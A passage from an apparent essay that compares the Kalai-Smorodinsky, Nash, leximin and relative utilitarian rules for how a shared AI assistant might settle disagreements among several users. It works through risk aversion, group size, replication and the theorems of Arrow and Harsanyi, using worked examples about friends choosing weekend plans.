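Both rules give a cautious person a smaller share, which many people would find unfair. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which Ana and Ben divide a pie. Ana is risk neutral, so a share x is worth x to her. Ben is risk averse, and a share y is worth √y to him, so he would accept a quarter of the pie for certain instead of a coin toss for the whole pie, while Ana would want half. If they can't agree, neither gets anything.

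If both were risk neutral, either rule would split the pie evenly. Because Ben is cautious, the utilities match those in the earlier tariff negotiation, with Ana in the European Union's place, so the Nash solution again gives her two thirds (0.667) and him one third. Starting from an even split, moving 1% of the pie to Ana raises her utility by 2% and lowers his by only about 1%, so the product of their utilities rises. It peaks when she has two thirds, where the two percentages are equal.

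The KS solution gives Ana 0.618 of the pie and Ben 0.382. At an even split, Ben already has 71% of his best case, because √0.5 is about 0.71, while Ana has only 50% of hers. The rule moves pie from him to her until each has about 62% of their best case. Ben gets a little more than under the Nash solution, but less than he would if he were less averse to risk.

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved a general result in 1981 for both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. When two people divide something and the possible agreements involve no risk, replacing one of them with somebody more risk averse who otherwise wants the same things always helps the other.

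The pie example also shows a weakness in the argument for monotonicity. When Ben changes from risk neutral to risk averse, every partial share becomes worth more to him relative to the whole pie, so the feasible set grows, while Ana's best case is still 1. Monotonicity requires that Ben's utility not fall, and under the KS solution it rises from 0.5 to 0.618, but his slice shrinks from 0.5 to 0.382. The axiom applies equally when there is more to share and when only Ben's attitude to gambling has changed, but the idea that better options should not hurt you is much less persuasive in the second case.

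Kıbrıs points out that every rule in this family is limited because it must give the same solution to any two situations with the same feasible set and fallback, however different they are physically. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, restated both theorems in terms of goods instead of utilities. Nash's theorem still holds if we add the condition that preferences over unavailable options don't matter. A similar version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky theorem holds only if the theory allows for bargaining over several goods, not just one.

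It's also odd that attitudes to risk affect the outcome when nobody takes a risk. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, criticize the Nash solution for this, since it gives Ana and Ben fixed shares of the pie even if lotteries are allowed. Roth's explanation was that each person fears the negotiations will fail, and a cautious person will concede more to avoid that. Volij and Winter object that the model doesn't include a chance of failure. The explanation is even weaker for a shared assistant that applies a rule, since there are no negotiations to fail.

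Volij and Winter then repeated the analysis with Menahem Yaari's theory of choice, which separates a person's attitude to risk from the value they place on money. If both people are risk averse, their degree of risk aversion no longer affects the Nash solution. If both enjoy risk, a person who becomes keener on it gets less, the opposite of the usual result. So the penalty for caution depends on measuring people's utilities by the gambles they would accept.

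There are exceptions even within the standard theory. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) considered agreements that might leave somebody worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse person then needs better terms to accept the risk, so caution can increase their share. An assistant that settles disagreements by lottery could easily create this situation, for instance if the losing side would rather have stayed at home.

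Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, found that the usual result, that more risk-averse bargainers get less, also depends on how people feel about the worst outcomes. For any bargainer, they construct a second who is more averse to every gamble except those that might end in no agreement or something about as bad. Under both rules, the second bargainer gets a larger share than the first would against every opponent. So knowing that Ben is generally cautious isn't enough to predict that he will get a smaller share.

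### What negotiators would agree to

Another argument for the Nash solution is that self-interested people might arrive at it without a mediator. In a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Each refusal delays the agreement and multiplies both people's utility by a factor δ. If each refusal reduces utility by 10%, δ is 0.9.

The proposer offers just enough that the other person would gain nothing by refusing. When both are risk neutral, the proposer's share s satisfies s = 1 − δs, because the other person could refuse and become the proposer a round later, so s = 1/(1 + δ). Garrido-Merchán gets 0.667 for δ = 0.5, 0.526 for δ = 0.9 and 0.5025 for δ = 0.99. Patient people therefore split almost evenly, but both rules recommend an even split here, so the result doesn't favor either one.

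The version with a cautious Ben can distinguish the Nash and KS solutions. If a share y is worth √y to him, the same reasoning gives Ana (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + δ²) of the pie when she proposes first. Her share is 0.701 for δ = 0.9 and 0.670 for δ = 0.99, and as δ approaches 1 it approaches the Nash share of two thirds, not the KS share of 0.618. This happens because Ana's proposal and Ben's counterproposal always have the same product of utilities. As Ana and Ben become more patient, their proposals converge from either side on the split where that product is largest. Kıbrıs reports that Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky established the general result in 1986.

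He also describes a game by Eric van Damme in which each person names a bargaining rule instead of a share. If the rules disagree, nobody may get more than their own rule gave them, and both rules then apply again to the remaining options. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both people to name the Nash solution.

An auction that Hervé Moulin designed in 1984 also leads to the KS solution. Each person bids a probability that talks will collapse if the other insists on their own best case, and the lower bidder makes the proposal. If Ana wins with a bid of 30%, Ben can expect 70% of his best case by holding out, so she has to offer him at least that. Both want to make the proposal, so they lower their bids until winning is no better than losing. For the Saturday plans, the bids settle at about 35%, and each friend gets about 65% of their best case.

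Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2007), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, produced both solutions from a single procedure. Two people make claims, and each accepts a compromise only if an ultimatum wouldn't get them more. The result is the Nash solution if they can't revise their claims and the KS solution if they can revise them freely.

Whether risk aversion is a disadvantage also depends on the bargaining procedure. In a model with incomplete information, Osborne found that a person's greater risk aversion can leave their opponent worse off, and that people may want to appear more risk-averse than they are.

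## What changes with more than two users

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved their theorem for two people, and it fails for three. Suppose Ana and Ben spend their Friday evenings with a third friend, Cleo. Ana enjoys only concerts, Ben enjoys only football matches, and Cleo is happy with either as long as they go out.

| Plan | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Cleo's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 1 | 0 | 1 |
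| Match | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay at home (fallback) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each friend's best case has a utility of 1, so equal relative gains mean equal utilities. If the assistant picks the concert with probability p and the match with probability q, Ana gets p, Ben gets q and Cleo gets p + q. These are equal only if p and q are both 0. The line from the fallback to the ideal point therefore leaves the feasible set immediately, so the solution is for all three friends to stay at home every Friday.

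The result is less drastic if the assistant can throw utility away, for example by not inviting Cleo. It can then alternate between the concert and the match and leave Cleo out half the time, which gives each friend 1/2. But inviting her every time gives (1/2, 1/2, 1), which is better for Cleo and no worse for the others, so the KS solution is efficient only in the weak sense that no other outcome is better for all three.

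This can't happen with two users. If Ana could gain without making Ben worse off, the assistant could mix in a little of Ben's favourite plan and make both better off than at the original point, so that point wasn't the highest on the line. With three users this argument fails, because giving up Cleo's extra utility, for example by leaving her at home, doesn't get Ana to more concerts or help the others in any other way.

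### Why no other rule keeps all the axioms

Roth's *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979) proves that for three or more people, no rule is efficient, symmetric and monotonic, even if monotonicity applies only when new options leave everybody's best case unchanged. So no rule that agrees with the KS solution for two people can have all three properties for larger groups.

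The example of the friends' Fridays shows this. When the only options are the concert and the match, every efficient lottery has the friends going out each week, so Cleo, who likes both, gets 1. Then a climbing trip becomes available, worth 1 to Ana, 1 to Ben and nothing to Cleo. Each friend likes two of the three outings, so the problem is symmetric, and an efficient, symmetric rule must give everyone 2/3. The earlier plans are all still available and each friend's best case is still 1, but Cleo's value has dropped from 1 to 2/3.

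Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015) showed in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* that giving up symmetry doesn't help. The same three outings illustrate why. If we remove the one outing that a particular friend dislikes, any efficient rule gives that friend 1. Under a monotonic rule, putting the outing back can't hurt anyone, so that friend must still get 1. This applies to each friend, so all three must get 1 when all the outings are available. But each outing pleases only two people, so the three utilities can't add up to more than 2. A designer willing to favour Ana over Ben and Cleo therefore still has to choose between efficiency and monotonicity.

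### Leximin

The usual fix, which keeps efficiency, is to maximise the smallest relative gain. Kıbrıs defines the rule this way for any number of people, and it gives (1/2, 1/2, 1) on Fridays. The linear programme for the KS solution already maximises the smallest relative gain, because its conditions let Cleo gain more than t.

Maximising the smallest relative gain doesn't always single out one outcome. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives an example in which three people can have relative gains of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.6, 0.7). The smallest gain is 0.6 in both, and no lottery can raise it, but the second outcome is plainly preferable. Leximin breaks such ties by maximising the smallest relative gain, then the second smallest, and so on. A computer can find the leximin outcome by solving the linear programme, fixing the relative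 gains of users whom no lottery can raise further without pushing someone else below t, and repeating the process for the rest.

With two users, leximin is the KS solution. With more than two, leximin is always efficient, so by Roth's theorem it can't be monotonic in the original sense. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, showed that leximin is the only rule that meets five axioms: efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and weaker versions of the two axioms that distinguish the Nash and KS solutions. Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, restates the two weaker axioms as follows.

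- Independence: if some options disappear, but the chosen outcome and everybody's best case remain, the choice stays the same.
- Individual monotonicity: if new options improve what Cleo can get, and the combinations of utilities open to everyone else stay the same, Cleo doesn't lose.

With two users, the second axiom is the same as the original, because Ben's possible utilities are the same whenever his best case is. With three, it is much weaker. The climbing trip lets Ana and Ben both get 1, which was impossible before, so the axiom no longer rules out a loss for Cleo. Chen (2000), in *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, found that individual monotonicity becomes a much stronger condition if it also considers outcomes that leave somebody below the fallback, and used this stronger condition to characterise leximin.

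Another drawback of leximin is that small changes can have large effects. Suppose that instead of the climbing trip the friends find a weekly quiz worth 0.51 to each of them. The quiz raises the smallest relative gain from 0.50 to 0.51, so leximin selects it every Friday. Ana and Ben each gain 0.01 and Cleo loses 0.49. If the quiz were worth 0.49 to each of them, leximin would never select it. An assistant that misjudged the quiz's value by 0.02 could therefore reduce Cleo's gain by almost half of her best case. The Nash solution is (1/2, 1/2, 1) with or without the quiz.

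Goel and Krishnaswamy also designed a procedure that lets people reach the leximin outcome without telling a mediator their preferences. The users work through a knockout tournament of proposals, which takes about log n steps for n users if everybody plays well. The procedure requires that the users know each other's preferences and that each user's favourite outcome leaves all the others with nothing. The second condition often holds for divisible goods, where each user's favourite outcome is to take everything, but it doesn't hold on Fridays because Cleo also enjoys Ana's concert.

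### When someone joins or leaves

The alternative is to keep equal relative gains and accept weak efficiency. The best argument for this comes from groups that grow. In *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983), William Thomson considered a newcomer who has to share what is already there. He proposed an axiom, population monotonicity, under which nobody already present should gain from the arrival. The idea is that if supporting the newcomer requires sacrifices, everybody should contribute. For any number of people, the KS solution is the only one that satisfies this axiom together with weak efficiency, scale invariance, continuity and equal treatment of the parties. Strong efficiency cannot replace weak efficiency here, as the Friday example shows.

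The KS solution passes because the newcomer brings no new options, so the best cases of the people already there don't change. Any lottery that gives everyone in the larger group a relative gain of at least t does the same for the original members, so the largest possible t can't rise when the group grows.

Leximin can fail this test. Suppose Ana and Cleo have two main plans, one worth 1 to Ana and 0.5 to Cleo, the other worth 0.5 to Ana and 1 to Cleo. Alternating between the plans gives each of them 0.75. Then Ben joins. He gets nothing from the first plan and 0.5 from the second. A third plan, which neither Ana nor Cleo had any use for before, is worth 1 to Ben, 1 to Cleo and nothing to Ana. Ana's and Ben's relative gains now add up to 1 whatever the assistant does, so leximin gives them 0.5 each. It chooses the second plan every time, which raises Cleo's gain from 0.75 to 1.

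Under equal relative gains, Cleo would fall to 0.5 along with Ana. The axiom requires this, but it's hard to see the point. "Everybody should contribute" is a sensible principle when contributions are useful, but Cleo's sacrifice doesn't help Ben or anyone else.

A group can also shrink. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a cake, everyone values cake in proportion to its size, and Ana can eat at most half of it. The KS solution gives Ana 20% and the others 40% each, so each gets 40% of the most they could have had. Cleo then leaves with her piece, and Ana and Ben apply the same rule to the rest. Ana could still eat 50% of the original cake, but Ben could now have at most 60%. The rule now gives Ana about 27% and Ben about 33%. Ben loses about 18% of his piece because Cleo left early, even though she took only her own share.

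The Nash solution gives each of them a third of the cake, and it still does after Cleo leaves. In 1988 Terje Lensberg made this stability an axiom, which says that if one user leaves with their agreed share, any two who remain should have no reason to reopen the agreement. Driesen thinks the axiom is too strong for anyone who believes best cases matter in bargaining. Cleo's departure reduced Ben's best case but not Ana's, so their relative positions changed. He proposes requiring stability only when the departure shrinks the remaining users' best cases in the same proportion. The KS solution meets this weaker requirement. His reply is coherent, but an assistant that used the KS solution for a group whose membership changes every week would have to explain to Ben why he now gets less.

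### A guarantee of one nth

The coin toss that guarantees two users half of their best case extends to n users. The assistant draws one user at random and carries out that user's best case, which by definition leaves nobody below the fallback. Each user gets their best case with probability 1/n and at least their fallback otherwise, so their average relative gain is at least 1/n. Since the assistant can choose this lottery, the highest minimum relative gain it can achieve is also at least 1/n.

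The proof covers leximin, and also equal relative gains if the assistant can discard utility. It doesn't cover the strictest version of the rule, under which all three friends stayed at home.

The guarantee is 25% of each person's best case for a group of four travellers, and 0.0001% for a chatbot with a million users and one set of default behaviours. No higher guarantee holds for every problem with n people, because when people who value money in proportion to its amount divide a fixed sum equally, each gets exactly 1/n of their best case. Most problems allow everyone a larger share. If a share y is worth √y to each of 100 people, an equal split gives everyone 10% of their best case instead of 1%. If the million chatbot users fall into five groups whose members want exactly the same behaviour, the assistant can draw a group at random instead of a user, which guarantees everyone 20%.

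The Nash solution also provides this guarantee, so the guarantee isn't a reason to prefer the KS solution. Suppose the Nash solution gave Ben less than 1/n of his best case. A small step of size ε towards his favourite outcome would increase his gain by a proportion of more than (n − 1)ε, while each of the other n − 1 users would lose at most a proportion ε of their gain. The product of the gains would rise, so the starting point couldn't have been the Nash solution. The utilitarian rule has no such guarantee, and on the Saturday plans it left Ben with nothing.

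### Nine Anas and one Ben

In the group example, the guarantee depended on how many kinds of user there were, not on how many people were in each group. The KS solution itself has this property whenever users share an output. If more people with exactly Ana's preferences join the Saturday example, where the plans are a long hike, a walk and a film, or two films, each of them enjoys the hike as much as Ana does.

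| Users | KS solution (each Ana, Ben) | Nash solution (each Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| One Ana and Ben | 6.52, 2.61 | 6.00, 3.00 |
| Two Anas and Ben | 6.52, 2.61 | 6.67, 2.50 |
| Nine Anas and Ben | 6.52, 2.61 | 9.00, 0.75 |

Adding another user identical to Ana doesn't change the KS solution, because it only repeats a condition already in the calculation. The Nash product, however, includes Ana's gain once for every Ana. With nine of them, the assistant maximises Ana's gain to the ninth power times Ben's gain, and the group goes on the long hike three Saturdays out of four. Ben gets 19% of his best case, not much more than the guaranteed 10%.

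Kalai's *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) showed that copying people in this way produces exactly the rules that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. These weighted Nash rules raise each party's gain to an exponent, which Kıbrıs describes as that party's bargaining power. So if Ana has twice Ben's bargaining power, the two of them reach the same result under the weighted Nash rule as two Anas and one Ben would with equal power.

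The second Ana also shows that the Nash solution violates population monotonicity, Thomson's axiom that no existing user may gain when a newcomer arrives. When she joins, the first Ana gains 0.67 and only Ben loses. Now suppose a rule is efficient and satisfies the axiom, and the newcomer is a copy of Ana. Neither Ana nor Ben may gain, so neither can lose, because the old outcome is still available and would then be better for someone and worse for no one. Any such rule therefore has to ignore copies when users share an output. Anyone who thinks nine people should obviously have more influence than one has to give up the axiom, even though it sounds reasonable when the newcomer is a stranger with different tastes.

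Ignoring copies is useful in practice because on many services anybody can open a second account. In Kalai's replication, every copy receives the same payoff as the original. Thomson's *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) shows that if the copies can instead divide a payoff among themselves, the KS solution depends on their number. Suppose Ana and Ben share 90 hours of computing time and value every hour equally. Each gets 45. If Ana registers a second account, the three accounts get 30 hours each, and she has 60. The Nash solution also gives each account 30 hours. Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo (2001), in *Replication invariance on NTU games*, call replication non-conflictual when each copy receives the original's payoff and conflictual when the copies divide a payoff.

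Whether the number of users who agree affects the KS solution therefore depends on what the users share. Nine people who agree count as one if they share a household's temperature or a model's default behaviour, but as nine if they share a budget.

### One user who holds everyone back

Now suppose that the newcomer on Saturdays is Dan, who wants only to play in a chess tournament. The tournament is worth 1 to him and nothing to Ana or Ben, and Dan gets nothing from their plans. If the assistant sends them to the tournament with probability w, Ana and Ben have their old arrangement for the rest of the time. Equal relative gains require

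15/23 × (1 − w) = w

and therefore w = 15/38. Everybody now has a relative gain of 0.395, where Ana and Ben used to have 0.652. Ana's utility falls from 6.52 to 3.95 and Ben's from 2.61 to 1.58. The Nash solution gives the tournament one Saturday in three and plan B the other two, for relative gains of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.33.

No single newcomer can do more damage than Dan, provided the others' best cases stay the same. The assistant can always divide the time between the old arrangement and the newcomer's favourite plan, so a relative gain of t never falls below t/(1 + t), the level it falls to with Dan. A second chess player would make no difference, but a second loner with a different hobby would reduce everybody's relative gain to 28%, and ten such people would reduce it to 9%.

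Chen and Hooker regard this as a serious defect of the rule. In their extreme case, one person can gain only if the others gain nothing, and everybody ends up with the fallback. This can happen only without lotteries or turn-taking, since otherwise the guarantee of 1/n applies. An assistant that has to plan a single Saturday could still face this problem. Every plan then leaves at least one of Ana, Ben and Dan with no gain, so the smallest relative gain is always 0. Leximin works better here because it also compares the second smallest gains, and so it chooses plan B, although Dan gains nothing from it.

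The effect on a large group is more troubling. Suppose 100 people want to see a film and one wants to play chess, and neither side gets anything from the other's plan. A majority vote would choose the film every time. The KS solution alternates between the two, so 100 people give up half of their evenings for one person. The Nash solution gives the chess player one evening in 101. The average relative gain is 50% under the KS solution and 98% under the Nash solution.

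People who want AI systems to protect minorities may find the KS solution attractive at first. A group that loses every vote gets nothing from majority rule, and a share in proportion to its size may be too small to be useful. Headcounts can also mislead when a model's users are a poor sample of the people it affects. When the split is 60 to 40, the KS solution gives each side half of the evenings, and many in the majority would probably accept that.

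But the rule protects minorities because they have preferences that nobody else has, not because their needs are greater. It scales each person's gains to their own best case, so the chess player gets half of the evenings even if chess is only slightly better than staying at home. It treats members of a persecuted group and a person with an unusual hobby alike, and it gives a minority more in total if its members disagree among themselves than if they are united. This seems hard to defend as a general principle for 101 people with equal claims on an assistant.

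A designer could make group size count again by treating each group as one party and weighting it by its size. Driesen gives an axiomatic basis for a family of weighted leximin rules, which allow relative gains in fixed proportions other than one to one. With a weight of 100 for the film-goers and 1 for the chess player, the chess player gets one evening in 101, as under the Nash solution. However, the result now depends on who defines the groups. If someone registers the film-goers as two clubs of 50, each with a weight of 50, the chess player's share rises to one evening in 51, although nobody's preferences have changed. Filtering out extreme users before computing the best cases has a similar drawback, because somebody has to decide who is extreme.

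The Nash solution does not require dividing users into groups, because it counts individuals. Some rules for training language models aim for the same kind of proportionality. The objection from numbers is weak when there are only two users, or a few parties that a designer has good reason to treat as equals, such as the two parents in a household or the member states of a treaty. It is strongest for a system with millions of users and one shared set of defaults.

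## Where the rule stands in social choice theory

A bargaining rule picks one outcome, but social choice theorists usually want a ranking of all the options from the group's point of view, so that the group still knows what to do if its first choice becomes unavailable. The KS solution extends to such a ranking if we order options by the smallest relative gain they give anyone. Among the Saturday plans, the walk and film (B) scores 0.6, while the long hike (A) and the two films (C) score 0 because each gives one friend no gain.

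Two theorems, by Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi, rule out this ranking. Each assumes conditions that seem hard to reject, so the question is which of those conditions a shared assistant must meet.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered procedures that turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists his conditions as follows.

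- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever coherent preferences people have.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the group always adopts.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x against y depends only on how its members rank x against y.

Except in very simple cases, no procedure meets all four. (With only two options, a majority vote does.)

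Independence is the condition that most voting rules break. One example is the Borda rule, which pooled reward models use, according to Halpern and colleagues. It gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Suppose 60 people rank X over Y over Z, and 40 rank Y over Z over X. Y beats X by 140 to 120. If the 40 people then lower their opinion of Z and rank Y over X over Z, X wins by 160 to 140, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

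The KS solution uses more information than Arrow allowed, because utilities show how much people prefer one option to another. That alone doesn't avoid the impossibility. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, cite a series of proofs, one of them co-written by Kalai, that the theorem still holds when people have utilities over lotteries. It holds because a person's utilities for just two options don't show how strong the preference between them is. Whatever numbers Ana attaches to x and y, we can rescale them so that her favourite is worth 1 and the other 0, which leaves only her ranking. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, conclude that comparing the strength of different people's preferences requires looking at further options, which violates independence.

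The KS ranking of two options also depends on the fallback and the best cases. For example, while all three plans are available, plan B ranks above a lottery that selects B 71% of the time and A 29%, because B's smallest relative gain is 0.60 and the lottery's is 0.53. If the cinema stops showing double bills, Ben's best case falls from 4 to 3 and the lottery ranks higher, by 0.71 to 0.60, even though neither friend's opinion of B or the lottery has changed.

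Breaking Arrow's condition is probably not a fault. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from the economist David Pearce about five children in a kindergarten. Four prefer x to y and one prefers y to x, so x looks better on the rankings alone. But under x the four get 1,001 toys each and the fifth child dies of a painful illness, while under y the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth child is cured. The rankings of x and y are the same with or without these details, so Arrow's condition forbids a group to use them. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls the condition an unfortunate idea and blames it on a philosophy of science that distrusted any talk of utility beyond what people's choices reveal.

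### Two conditions called independence

Nash's independence axiom is easy to confuse with Arrow's condition. Peitler and Schlag help by splitting Arrow's requirement into two parts. Arrow stated that a group's view of the available options must not depend on anyone's preferences about unavailable ones. He also took for granted what they call menu independence, which means that removing an option doesn't change how the group ranks the rest.

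The KS solution meets the requirement that Arrow stated, since it ignores everything outside the feasible set. It fails menu independence, as the double bill shows. Nash's axiom is a weak form of menu independence that requires only that the winning option still win when other options are removed. The axiom compares two lists of options under the same preferences, whereas Arrow's stated condition compares two sets of preferences over the same list.

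The Nash solution therefore passes Nash's test but fails the pairwise version of Arrow's. A coin toss between A and B is worth 8 to Ana and 1.5 to Ben, so its product of gains is 12, compared with 18 for B. If Ana has a standing offer worth 5, her gains shrink by 5 and the products become 4.5 for the toss and 3 for B. The toss now ranks higher, though again neither friend has changed their mind about the two options.

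Menu independence is also debatable, because what counts as a fair share can depend on which other options are available. In Amartya Sen's example, which Peitler and Schlag repeat, a guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would happily take one if there were two.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem is harder to dismiss as an objection to the KS solution, because it starts from utilities and lotteries. *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) describes Harsanyi as going against the prevailing view with two papers, in 1953 and 1955, that based a theory of social welfare on the then new theory of choice under risk.

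The 1955 theorem makes three assumptions. Every member of the group ranks lotteries by their average utility. The group's own preference obeys the same expected-utility axioms. And if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too. It follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

W = λ₀ + λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

If the group also sides with its members whenever some of them gain and nobody loses, the weights can all be positive.

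Peitler and Schlag mention that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired. Their version works by finding lotteries between which everyone is indifferent. For Ana and Ben, one such lottery selects A with probability 4/9 and C with probability 5/9. Another selects B with probability 20/27 and leaves them at home otherwise. Both are worth 4.44 to Ana and 2.22 to Ben, so the group has to be indifferent as well. If the group's utility for staying at home is 0, that means

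4/9 × W(A) + 5/9 × W(C) = 20/27 × W(B)

and therefore W(B) = 0.6 W(A) + 0.75 W(C). Write λ₁ for W(A)/10 and λ₂ for W(C)/4, and this becomes W(B) = 6λ₁ + 3λ₂, which is a weighted sum of Ana's 6 and Ben's 3. The group can value A and C however it likes, but its value for B then follows.

The ranking behind the KS solution can't have this form. A coin toss between A and C gives each friend half of their best case, so it scores 0.5, while A and C each score 0. A group that obeys the expected-utility axioms can't rank the toss above both of its possible results, because it values the toss at their average.

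The solution itself has the same problem, even with B available. It selects only the KS lottery of 87% B and 13% A. The only weights (up to a common factor) under which no option beats this lottery are 3 for Ana and 4 for Ben, and they make A and B equally good. A group with those weights would be just as content to go on the long hike every Saturday, and it would have no reason to prefer the lottery to B.

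Peitler and Schlag prove that no group preference of Harsanyi's kind can reproduce either the KS or the Nash solution. They use the simplest problem, in which one plan gives Ana everything and the other gives Ben everything. Both rules choose a coin toss between the two plans over either plan itself. They say that this result was well known and that it applies to any rule that requires treating people equally before lots are drawn.

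### Fair chances

Harsanyi's theorem can also be turned against the expected-utility axioms. In 1967 Peter Diamond argued that a group is right to prefer a coin toss when two people have equal claims to something that only one of them can have. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* retells his case with Robbie and Bobbie. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply hand the good to Robbie, even though one of the two gets nothing either way. The toss gives both what Diamond called a "fair shake" (quoted in *Fairness and risk attitudes*). Bradley and Stefánsson explain this preference by arguing that a half chance of a good can be worth more than half of the good.

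The usual reply is that this attitude makes a group change its mind for no good reason. Suppose the friends' assistant draws lots and the long hike wins. If a lottery was better than the hike before the draw, it still seems better afterward, so the assistant should draw again, and if it recalculated the KS solution after every draw, it would never book anything.

Bradley and Stefánsson describe a version in which the decision maker is tempted to change course. She can give a prize to one person outright, or accept a small loss to flip a coin between two others. She prefers the coin flip because it gives two people a chance. After the flip, however, those chances are gone, and she can avoid the loss by giving the prize to the first person. If she expects to do this, she can't sincerely offer anyone a fair chance.

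They answer that the losers benefited from having had a real chance, and that abandoning the plan afterwards would destroy that benefit. Drawing again would destroy it too. If Robbie wins the toss and the decision maker tosses again, Bobbie had an overall chance of three quarters and Robbie only one quarter. So the decision maker has a reason to stick to the first result.

A group can be consistent over time if its past commitments count. This seems workable for a shared assistant, which has to fix the lottery in advance, record the draw and act on the result. Bradley and Stefánsson also point out that the group's preference no longer violates the axioms if we include the chances people had in the description of each outcome. But the axioms then rule out very little, and the weighted sum that Harsanyi derived from them no longer applies to Ana's and Ben's original utilities alone.

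Diamond's argument is strongest when only one person can have the good. It supports the KS lottery on the Saturday plans much less strongly, because plan B gives both friends a decent day without any lottery. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, defends the opposite approach, which is to judge how fair the final outcomes are rather than how fair the chances are. One criterion he studies takes the smallest gain in each possible outcome and averages these gains. On relative gains, B scores 0.60. The KS lottery scores 0.52, because Ben gets nothing 13% of the time.

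This approach obeys the expected-utility axioms, so by Harsanyi's theorem it has to give up unanimity. For example, a short stroll might be worth 4 to Ana and 1.6 to Ben, or 40% of each friend's best case. Both would rather toss a coin between A and C, which is worth 5 to Ana and 2 to Ben. The criterion scores the stroll at 0.40 and the toss at 0, so an assistant that used it would choose the stroll for the sake of fairness between its users, even though both prefer the toss.

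### Adding relative gains instead of equalising them

Peitler and Schlag think an arbitrator should obey the expected-utility axioms, and they ask which rules satisfy them. They also require the group's ranking to respect unanimity and to ignore people's names. No rule meets all these conditions together with both parts of Arrow's independence requirement, so they weaken one part at a time.

The weaker conditions use the notion of a comparable option. An option is comparable to a list if, for each person, some lottery over the list is exactly as good as the option. This means that nobody thinks the option is better than everything on the list or worse than everything on it.

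- Keep the condition that preferences over unavailable options don't count, and require only that removing comparable options leaves the ranking of the rest unchanged. The one remaining rule rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best, then adds them up.
- Keep full menu independence, and require only that preferences over comparable unavailable options don't count. The one remaining rule also adds rescaled utilities, but the 0 and the 1 are each person's worst and best among all conceivable options, available or not.

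Both theorems need at least 2n + 4 conceivable options for n people. Adding up utilities on a 0-to-1 scale is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens had already derived the version with a fixed set of options in 1999, from a different weakening of Arrow's axioms.

The Saturday plans show where the equal weights come from. If A and C were the only options, each friend's favourite would be the other's worst option. The friends would differ only in name, so the group has to be indifferent between A and C. Adding B and staying at home can't change this, because both options are comparable. By Harsanyi's theorem, W is a weighted sum, so W(A) = W(C) means that 10λ₁ = 4λ₂, and each friend's best case counts the same.

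For bargaining problems, Peitler and Schlag recommend the version that depends on the available options. They leave out everything that puts somebody below the fallback and maximise

(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) + … + (uₙ − dₙ)/(aₙ − dₙ)

These are the same relative gains that the KS solution makes equal. The rule adds them up and picks B.

| Option | Relative gains (Ana, Ben) | Sum | Smallest | Average smallest after the draw |
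|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.60, 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss, A or C | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 87% B, 13% A | 0.65, 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Adding up the users' utilities has a practical advantage. The assistant can always choose a single plan instead of a lottery, because a lottery's expected sum is never higher than the sum for the best plan it contains.

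Adding utilities also gives up most of the protection that makes the KS solution attractive. If a second Ana joins, the sums are 2 for A, 1.95 for B and 1 for C, so the group goes on the long hike every Saturday and Ben gets nothing. When Ana and a cautious Ben divide a pie, adding gives Ben a quarter of it, compared with a third under the Nash solution and 38% under KS. Harsanyi's axioms support adding utilities only if a group has to evaluate lotteries the way a single rational person would. Diamond's example makes that doubtful, because a group's choice can be unfair to some of its members, a problem that doesn't arise when one person chooses only for themselves.

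Yves Sprumont's *On relative egalitarianism* (2012) drops the requirement. Sprumont objects that relative utilitarianism ranks a coin toss between A and C no higher than choosing C. His rule applies leximin to utilities on the 0-to-1 scale. He credits Kalai and Smorodinsky with the first modern formulation of the idea, but their solution picks a point from a feasible set, while his rule ranks all the lotteries.

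Sprumont proves that only his rule meets five axioms. Three are standard: the group respects unanimity, ignores who holds which preferences, and disregards people who are indifferent between the two options it is comparing. A fourth says that adding options doesn't change the ranking of the old ones if everybody's best and worst options stay the same. Sprumont admits that he knows no compelling ethical reason for this axiom and defends it as convenient.

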